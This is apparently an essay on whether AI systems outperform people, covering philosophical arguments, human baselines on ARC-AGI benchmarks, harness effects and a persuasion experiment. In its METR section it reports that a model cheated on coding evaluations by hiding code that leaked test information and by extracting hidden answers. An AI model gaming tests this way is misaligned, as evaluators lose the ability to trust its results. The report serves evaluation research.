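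It does show that, but size still matters when we ask how a particular machine works. A table of every product of two ten-digit numbers would have nearly 10²⁰ entries. No pocket calculator could store it, so we can tell without opening one that it must compute its answers. Likewise, a language model is far too small to store a reply to every possible conversation. This proves that it isn't Block's machine, though not that it is intelligent. Maudlin adds that language models show how small an unintelligent system with good answers can be, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he was supposed to be arguing for.

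Unlike Searle's room, Block's machine would fail if the conversation went on long enough. It has no replies for anything after the first hour, so a perfect score in that hour is no evidence that it would do well in the second. This matters if the claim that AI outperforms people is meant to cover questions nobody has asked yet.

Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, brings up Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do mathematics. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed the conditions of the tests and found that Hans did well only if he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Hans could answer correctly without doing arithmetic because questioners unknowingly made small movements when he reached the right number, and he stopped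 tapping when they did.

Peter Hacker, an Oxford philosopher, takes a different approach that he learned from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein held that "a machine cannot think" is not an empirical statement, since we say only of human beings, and of things like them, that they think. Hacker holds that words such as "think" and "believe" get their meaning from the lives of creatures that perceive, want things and act for reasons. On this view, "thinks" no more applies to a computer than "married" applies to a number, and making the computer faster would not change that.

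If Hacker is right, no machine can outthink anybody, because machines can't think. A strict follower might also deny that a computer plays chess. But we can report the result without the word "play" by saying that the moves on the screen beat the moves Kasparov chose. We can reword any measurement this way, so Hacker's view changes how we may describe a machine's victory but doesn't diminish it.

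His view also depends on people continuing to talk as they do now. Wittgenstein tied the meaning of a word to its use, and Turing expected that use to change. If most people come to say that machines think, and understand one another when they say it, a follower of Wittgenstein needs some further reason to call this a mistake. A reader of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, draws a different lesson from Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein pointed out that no single definition covers everything we call a game. If aliens arrived whose favorite pastime was staring at a rock, we could argue forever about whether that was a game. The reader thinks we would do better to invent new categories, both for the aliens' pastime and for AI.

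The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed the question in a 1984 talk, saying that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that fish swim and submarines don't, while Russian speakers can use the same verb for both. The choice of verb doesn't affect a submarine's speed or depth, and a navy can measure both whichever verb people use.

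The comparison with submarines works well for outperforming, but less well for thinking in general. Nothing else depends on whether submarines swim, but how we ought to treat a machine could depend on whether it has a mind. The reader who brought up the rock-staring aliens says that one of the main reasons to ask about human-level intelligence is to decide whether AIs are *moral patients*, beings whose interests count for their own sake. A ranking by performance wouldn't decide that, since we don't think people who are bad at chess matter less than grandmasters.

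Suppose a program gets the highest mark in every Chinese exam ever set. The four arguments apply to different claims about the program.

| Claim about the program | Which argument could count against it? |
|---|---|
| It wrote better exam answers than any person did | None of them |
| It will also do better on exams that nobody has set yet | Block's, if it got its marks by looking up stored answers |
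| It understands Chinese better than people do | Searle's |
| It thinks better than people do | Hacker's; Dijkstra would say the claim doesn't matter |

### Winning by definition

Paul Armer complained that people who deny that machines are intelligent often win the argument by defining "thinking" as something only people do. Hacker could answer that he didn't invent the definition and is only describing how we use the word. That is fair as long as he draws no conclusions about what machines will do. A translator might reason that machines can't think, so no machine will ever translate better than she does. But that is a prediction about translations, and the meaning of "think" can't support it.

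People can make the same mistake in favor of machines. Someone might define superhuman AI as AI that does most paid work better than we do, watch a company build it, and conclude that machines are now superior to human beings. That conclusion goes well beyond the definition, and it is the inference Vallor most wants to prevent.

Another complaint is that people redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. The economics writer Noah Smith made it recently in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He says that a century ago, people would probably have counted quick calculation and a good memory as intelligence. Once computers had both, he argues, we reserved the word for what they still couldn't do, such as recognizing patterns and holding a conversation, and now they do much of that too. Smith doesn't show what people meant a century ago, but we can check his claim against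 older statements. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, notes that Goethe called chess a touchstone of human intelligence. Few people would say so now that a phone can beat the world champion.

Changing your mind about what chess shows can be legitimate. Doctors who believed only sick people had a certain substance in their blood would stop using it as a test after finding it in healthy people, and nobody would accuse them of redefining the disease. Someone who thought only a broadly intelligent being could play great chess could likewise learn from Deep Blue that an enormous search is enough. Smith himself says we withheld the word "intelligence" from early computers because their powers were so narrow.

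If critics say in advance what result would persuade them, we can tell whether they later learn from the results or evade them. A reader of Leiter Reports argued that language models have no notion of how things are outside text. As evidence, he cited a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked current models to draw a possum and label its body parts. He reported that they drew the animal well but might label a foot as an ear. Another reader thought this was probably just an engineering problem and expected models to pass such a test within one to three years. If they do, and the first reader admits that they know something about bodies, the test was a real one. He would be evading the result if he instead said that labeling possums never mattered.

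Critics of AI also accuse researchers of moving the goalposts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that Chen and colleagues made AGI easier to reach by redefining it. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and only later came to mean good benchmark scores. Vallor makes the same accusation but gives a different original meaning, a machine equivalent to a human mind, and cites an IBM definition that requires self-aware consciousness. Legg and Hutter's formula, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite as an early standard, counts only how well an agent achieves its goals, so an agent with no consciousness could score well on it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), agrees that the meaning of the term has slipped. But since even the critics disagree about what AGI originally meant, we can't decide which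 meaning to use just by showing that it has changed.

### Better at the task without being more intelligent

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, avoided much of this dispute in his 1960 paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by writing that machines often "transcend man in the performance of tasks" even when they don't surpass human intelligence in any way. He added that they are much faster and more precise over a limited range. His main example was an IBM checkers program that learned from its own games. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy at finishing off an opponent.

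Wiener thought this was enough to make machines dangerous. They act faster than we can follow, so we might not understand what one is doing until it has finished, and criticism is useless after the damage is done. He compared us to a driver who reacts too slowly to stop the car before it hits a wall. Sixty-three years before Bengio, Wiener described many of the same worries without needing to call the machine superhuman.

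He also described how a machine could win every test and still do badly. Suppose engineers train a program on a war game whose rules for winning don't match the country's goals. The program might then win on points with a strategy that destroys the country. In a milder example, a machine running a factory for maximum output could outperform every rival in bottles per day, yet fill the warehouses with bottles nobody will buy and bankrupt the owner. In both cases, the designers chose a measure that left out what they cared about. People could discover the mistake by observation, without a theory of consciousness, though perhaps too late.

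Wiener's distinction is easy to apply to a program that can only play checkers, but it becomes harder to apply as a machine's abilities grow. He expected that the brain would remain better at some level for a long time, but that this level might keep rising. If machines came to lead even on tasks that nobody had prepared them for, anyone who still said that they surpassed us only in performance would have to explain what else intelligence consists of.

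### The *Nature* comment and its critics

Chen and colleagues think there is nothing else to look for, since we judge one another's intelligence by behavior too. They meet several objections by arguing that intelligence doesn't require whatever the machine lacks. Passages that Daily Nous and its readers quote include these:

- Language models don't set their own goals. Neither would the Oracle of Delphi, if we imagine it as a system that answers accurately but only when somebody asks.
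- Language models have no bodies. But we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.
- Language models need far more examples than a child does. But a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

Will Conner, who commented there, thought these answers were too quick. The alien and the oracle may show that something can be *intelligent* without a body or goals of its own, but Chen and colleagues claim *general* intelligence, which might require more. He also pointed out that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals with the help of technology, so he is a poor comparison for a brain in a vat. The chess example is stronger, at least if the claim is about how well a system plays. If the claim is about how well it would learn a new game, the two masters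 differ in the ability we want to measure.

A reader of Leiter Reports objected that language models have huge memories and use vast amounts of data and energy, and said he would expect a person with similar resources to do at least as well. He compared testing them against people to firing a projectile from an enormous cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. He suggests comparing a machine with a person who uses the same energy and space. That would be a reasonable test, but it answers a different question. The original comparison is enough for someone who only wants to know which performs better, whatever resources each uses.

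In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison treats both human minds and language models as black boxes, when only human minds are. We don't fully understand how human minds work. But people built language models to predict the next token, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains their behavior well enough without assuming that they understand anything. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system's cognitive behavior "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone".

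No machine could be expected to meet this demand, even though it sounds like a request for evidence. Every machine works by some mechanism, and once engineers know it, the machine's behavior gives them no reason to look for anything more. Explaining the mechanism also doesn't rule out intelligence, as Vannacci thinks it does. We can fully account for a calculator by describing its circuits, and it still adds. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain equally well, we wouldn't count as intelligent by the same test. Vannacci could reply that people don't have to pass because we get the concept of intelligence from them, but his test would then exempt people while being impossible for machines to pass.

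Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that similar behavior can come from very different processes, but they offer better evidence. They cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models remained confident. This difference matters even to someone who doesn't care how a model works inside, because an editor who relied on the models' ratings could be badly misled. It is also a difference in performance, since a test could penalize unjustified confidence and measure whether newer models do better.

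In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), Rodriguez Louro and Rodger call the comparison a category error. They argue that human intelligence belongs mainly to groups, so testing a machine against one person leaves out most of it. Scientists, for example, depend on shared language, shared methods and one another's criticism, and diverse groups can outperform even their best members.

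Their evidence supports a different comparison, between a machine and a team. That comparison is not a category error, since the finding that groups can outperform their best members itself came from comparing individuals with groups. They also write that AI won't surpass us until machines can take part in the collective, embodied and ethical side of thinking, and that there is no evidence they can. New evidence could change that, which would be impossible if the comparison were a category error.

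### What would change anyone's mind?

Bengio used to think that superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away, but the evidence of ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to revise this to between 5 and 20 years. His definition doesn't say how many tasks make a "vast array", so people could disagree about whether superhuman AI had arrived, but it is clear what sort of results would count. The other writers differ on whether results could change their minds, and on what else might.

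| Writer | Would test results change their mind? | What else might? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, if models turned out to fail at ordinary conversation or expert problems | Probably not facts about the mechanism |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Partly, if models were reliable on unfamiliar tasks | Evidence that models weigh reasons and uncertainty as people do |
| Maudlin | No | Evidence that the machine produces its answers in much the way we do |
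| Searle | No | Evidence that the machine has whatever powers of the brain produce understanding |
| Hacker | No | A change in what we mean by "think" |

When a commenter on Daily Nous asked Maudlin whether good enough results could ever persuade him, he answered, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not." He reasons that a glance is enough to recognize fruit in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if we knew that people had spent years making convincing imitations. We would then want to know where the fruit came from. Maudlin's position is therefore partly empirical, since he would consider evidence about how a machine works. Hacker's is entirely conceptual, because no fact about the machine would affect it.

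Suppose two people agree on every prediction about a translation program, including what it will cost and which texts it will get wrong. One says that it outperforms translators, and the other denies this because the program doesn't understand what it translates. By Chalmers's test, their dispute about its translations is only about the word "outperforms".

They might still disagree about whether the program experiences meaning. Asking it would not help, because companies have trained models to say that they aren't conscious. As a reader of Leiter Reports points out, this means a denial isn't evidence either way. There may be a fact about this that no present test can detect, but it would concern the program's mind and not the quality of its translations, on which they already agree.

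The rest of their disagreement could be about people. Vallor fears that if we keep calling productive machines superhuman, we will come to see ourselves as slow, inefficient machines, and run schools and workplaces accordingly. This is partly another prediction, and her evidence for it is weak. She mentions that young Americans' love of reading is at its lowest in decades and that parents have little confidence in education, but she doesn't show that talk about AI caused either. Even if the two people also agreed about those effects, one might still care more than the other about a child who gets the right answers but has stopped enjoying books, and more accurate translations wouldn't change either person's mind about that.

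## Which people, on which tasks, under which conditions?

Someone who sets aside questions about understanding and compares only results still has to specify the system, people, tasks, measure and conditions. Changing one of these can turn a machine's win into a loss even if all the answers stay the same.

### Whose score is the human score?

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to resize some colored shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape.

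*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes testing candidate puzzles on 407 people, who worked alone at computers and earned a fee for turning up plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, which is why its leaderboard can give the human score as 100 percent. In the same tests, though, only 75 percent of people's attempts succeeded when grouped by puzzle. Some puzzles have more than one test grid, and people solved 66 percent of the individual grids they tried.

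Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives an average human score of 60 percent. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* counts only the puzzles that ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems, and puts the average at 53 percent or lower. Nine or ten people tried each of these puzzles, and on average about 4.8 solved it. The post suggests that easier training puzzles may have raised the 75 percent figure.

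| Human baseline | Figure | Does an AI that scores 70% beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% | No |
| Attempts, grouped by puzzle | 75% | No |
| Attempts at single test grids | 66% | Yes |
| Average score, according to Epoch AI | 60% | Yes |
| Average on the ranking puzzles, according to the forum post | 53% or lower | Yes |

The forum post also reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85 percent, which is higher than every average in the table but lower than the 100 percent on the leaderboard.

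The 100 percent describes a panel, and no member of the panel needs to come near it. Suppose nine people try each puzzle and each has an even chance of solving it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

1 − (1 + 9)/2⁹

or about 98 percent, although the average person solves only half the puzzles. The foundation then dropped the puzzles that fewer than two people had solved, which guaranteed a score of 100. A machine could get the same help if we ran nine AI systems and gave them credit for every puzzle that any two of them solved.

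The leaderboard's human score of 98 percent on the older ARC-AGI-1 came from one person who tried all 100 private puzzles. The human score was two points higher on the newer benchmark, even though its puzzles are harder for people. ARC Prize (2025) announced that the new version kept "the same relative ease for humans". But Chollet and colleagues write that people could often solve the old puzzles almost instantly, while all the new ones take some deliberate thought.

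The averages have a different problem, which is that they may understate how many puzzles people could solve if they kept trying. Chollet and colleagues counted looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt. Participants had 90 minutes and earned money for each success, so, as the forum post points out, the best way to earn more was to skip anything that looked hard. Someone who skipped a hard puzzle after ten seconds was recorded as having failed it.

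In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) removed unmotivated participants. They gave similar but easier puzzles to people online, and noticed that pretending to fail was always faster than trying. They excluded 67 of 482 participants, 55 for giving empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers and 12 for failing at least two extremely simple puzzles. The rest averaged between 83 and 97 percent on each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Removing people who don't try makes sense if the baseline should show what people can do, but an employer who wants to know what hired workers will do might prefer to leave them in.

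The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, offers a much stronger group of people to compare against. Seven of the 666 contestants earned perfect scores, and two companies claimed that their AI systems did too. If the claims are right, the systems beat about 99 percent of the contestants and tied with the other 1 percent, whom they couldn't have beaten because nobody can score above full marks. The results don't show how the systems compare with professional mathematicians, who aren't allowed to enter. The contestants' marks are official, and a company's claim deserves the same confidence only if independent graders have marked its proofs to the same standard.

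### Who decides which answers are right?

Claims of "superhuman" scores were common in language research before today's chatbots. By the early 2020s, language models had passed the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two benchmarks of reading and language understanding. Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined these results in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* ("NLU" is natural language understanding). They found that on some tests the human score came from a small sample of the questions, while the models had answered all of them. Some of the answer keys also contained errors, which lower the score of a person who answers correctly and may raise the score of a model that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the key. Models have improved enormously since then, so these findings don't show what they can do now, but any comparison of a new model with an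 old baseline still has that baseline's faults.

An answer key can also be doubtful because the question has no agreed answer. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) put 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, dark humor and morality, to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 percent of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. The official answer for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people's average rating was 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

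A model that agreed with this answer key 90 percent of the time would score twice as high as people. But whether a remark is supportive depends on how people take it, so the score would show only that the model agreed with whoever wrote the key and disagreed with most other people. Calling the model superhuman would be a mistake about what the test measures, however well the model scored.

The 45 percent figure could partly reflect how people had to answer. Ying and colleagues asked them to move a slider for each option instead of picking one, then converted the slider positions into right and wrong answers. Someone who thought a remark mildly supportive might have answered differently if forced to pick one option. But the benchmark requires a single choice on questions where people's opinions vary by degree, which is one of Ying and colleagues' criticisms of it.

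They distinguish *human-level* AI, which matches or exceeds people's accuracy, from *human-like* AI, which has similar doubts and makes similar mistakes. A program that proves theorems in a way no person would could be human-level without being human-like. The complaint about labels applies to benchmarks of human-likeness and to subjective questions, but hardly to mathematics, where a proof can be wrong even if most people accept it.

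In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and used it to review 115 existing ones. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about the gap between people and machines. Readers can't tell which claim a baseline score supports if they don't know who the people were, how they were paid or how many questions they answered.

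### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, has much better documentation. It consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player, human or machine, has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 of these games. The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and attempts during a test.

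Both percentages compare the model with human players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing center in San Francisco. Each person saw a game only once and had one attempt at it. At least ten people tried each game that ARC Prize has made public.

For each level of a game, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the middle one as the baseline. If the number of people is even, it takes the less efficient of the middle two, so the baseline among four people is the third best. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* then gives the AI's score for the level as

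(*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI took. Squaring punishes waste heavily. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. An AI that beats the person can score at most 115 percent on that level, which stops one lucky shortcut from covering for failures elsewhere.

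Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5. Suppose the human baseline is ten actions on every level. An AI matches it on the first two levels, takes 20 actions on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 31.7%

although it completed four levels out of five. The total score is the average over all the games.

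Only actions that affect the game count toward the score. A player can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points, so the score measures how much experience of the game the player needed.

A score of 100 percent is harder to reach than the phrase "human baseline" suggests, because people who never finished a level don't affect its baseline. People completed the whole game in 145 (42 percent) of the 342 attempts the foundation lists for its 25 public games. At least two people finished each game, but in one game only two of fourteen did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public records that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

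OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the records it used are open to anyone. The estimate of 48 percent for the average person covers only the public games. Astra's scores come from a set that is harder for both people and machines, so the average person would probably score below 48 percent there. Even Astra's lower score therefore probably beats the average person, although it falls well short of 100.

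ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarizes long conversations when they are close to exceeding its memory. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

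| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

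ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7 percent in the Standard harness as the like-for-like figure because every company's model can run in that harness on the same terms. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so a high score with it could come from the model, the features or both. The Next Web reports that many people, including its own writers, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Comparing the two models' Standard scores still shows an eightfold improvement, rather than a nearly thirteenfold one.

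The foundation already had a reason to distrust harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes harnesses that researchers built after studying a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on its own and 97.1 percent with one of these harnesses. On another game, the model scored 0 percent with or without the harness. The high score reflected what the researchers had learned about one kind of game. This is a good reason to reject harnesses made for the test, but it doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains nothing about the games.

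OpenAI argues that the generic harness misrepresents its models. In the version it examined, the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models, and normally runs them, with their earlier reasoning available. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

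Firestone suggests fixing unequal conditions by putting human limits on the machine or the machine's limits on people. By his standard, neither harness gives a perfectly fair comparison with human players. People in the testing center could remember why they had made their last move, while a model in the Standard harness can do so only if it wrote the reason down. But the model has a notepad, which the people did not have. Putting the machine's limits on people would require players who forget their plans after every move but can leave themselves notes.

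"Like for like" therefore means comparing one company's model with another's. The 62.7 percent figure is the right one for judging which model is best under equal conditions, but the adapter results are better evidence of whether Astra, given a memory, can learn these games as efficiently as people. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and it now says that Astra has surpassed them on this measure.

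People still cost less than the run that scored 99.9 percent. That run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. According to the forum post, the opposite is true on ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 52.9 percent of the puzzles for $1.90 each, less than the $5 that people received for a correct solution.

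### Does a task count as solved if the machine cheated?

How long people and machines have to work can also reverse a result, as RE-Bench showed. METR's *time horizon* uses time differently. It expresses how difficult a task is by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and recorded how reliably the model completed each one. Models usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a curve through the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

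1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50 percent time horizon, because the chance of success is exactly one half when *t* equals *H*. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours has an 80 percent chance on a two-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 32-hour one.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading the horizon as how long the AI can keep running. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. The figure also doesn't mean that the model does as well as the people who set the times, since it fails half of the tasks at that length.

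METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to check its work. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

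METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The measured horizon depends heavily on how we score cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if we exclude the tasks where it cheated. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 percent, so the first rule puts it below the length of these tasks, the second above it, and the third exactly at it.

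Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated makes the estimate much less certain. Sol cheated on several of the longest tasks, and without those METR had little evidence about how it does on long work. The interval therefore runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work for one person.

The right rule depends on what we want the horizon to measure. A company that hires a programmer to fix a program gets nothing from an answer copied out of a test, so it makes sense to count cheating as failure when the claim is about useful work. But a student who copies an answer might have been able to work it out, and Sol might also have solved some of these tasks without cheating. For a claim about competence, 11.3 hours could therefore be too low, while the figure of over 270 hours counts problems that Sol avoided as solved.

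More evidence could narrow the gap. METR could fix the bugs that Sol exploited, or reword the instructions, and run the same tasks again. It says prompts and wording can affect how often a model cheats. This would show what Sol does when it can't cheat, but somebody would still have to decide whether a model that cheats whenever it can should count as good at the job.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to review and approve its post, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

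### A claim with the gaps filled in

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion by how far people's opinions moved. This allowed a precise comparison even though people disagree about what makes a good argument. They ran four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations, and published their plans for each before collecting the data.

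In the first experiment, participants recruited online rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. Participants then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The conversations that aimed to persuade typically lasted 14 minutes.

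The human side included 56 elite debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest, and four were world champions. They chose the ten statements by vote, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

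| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's lead over the debaters has a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who opposed a statement at first, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various human groups.

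Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately, because an average can obscure an exceptional person. The most persuasive human moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, and the AI by 13.9. This method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16. The AI also led on all ten statements. On this evidence, its advantage comes close to dominance, at least over the persuaders and statements in the study.

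The researchers then tried two ways of closing the gap. For one, they gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved opinions, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The gap between these debaters and the AI in the same experiment was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The debaters' own improvement of one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

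The second way was to handicap the AI, which is one of Firestone's remedies. Debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message, while the AI had sent 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Conditions still weren't completely equal, because the AI's conversations ran to more exchanges, 6.4 on average compared with 4.7.

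A political campaign that wants to change minds by text message can use the AI at full speed, so the 4.6-point lead over debaters applies to it. The tie matters more for the claim that AI finds better arguments than debaters. That claim has to be tested with the handicapped AI, whose results give no evidence for it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the handicapped one about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such factual claims predicted very well how far opinions moved.

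The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. A persuader could therefore win on this measure while leaving people worse informed. Anyone who takes "persuades better" to mean that people end up with sounder opinions would need to measure soundness separately.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain than the ratio,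 because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

Evidence can settle the claim about debaters once its details are stated. In typed conversations with strangers, typically 14 minutes long, leading AI models prompted to supply information moved people's ratings of ten policy statements 4.6 points further on average than 56 elite debaters did. Another team could repeat the experiment and find that this is wrong. The result doesn't cover speech, where a debater's voice and presence might help, or conversations between friends. The software also slowed the debaters down, since they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied.

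Even this claim doesn't specify when the opinions are measured. Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversations. In September 2026, typically ten months later, the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. In a separate follow-up about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave.

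## Does beating people on tests show that AI beats them at work?

The persuasion experiments mostly measured opinions at the end of a conversation, but a political campaign needs people to hold those opinions on election day. Most tests of AI have a similar gap between what they measure and what an employer would pay for. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability that people say it measures.

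Suppose a law firm chooses its secretaries with a typing test. The fastest typist is the best secretary only if several other things are true:

- The test samples the work. Secretaries also deal with clients, find documents and notice when a contract has the wrong date on it.
- The scoring tracks the value of the work. A test that takes off one point per error treats a typo in an email like a missing zero in a contract.
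- The result holds outside the test. Someone who types quickly in a quiet room may slow down when the phones ring.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked at how often AI benchmarks meet conditions like these. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Condition | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
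| The test samples the work | Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 12.3% took all their questions from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% took some that way. |
| The scoring tracks value | 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, and 13.0% at least partly on human ratings. |
| The result holds outside the test | 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. |

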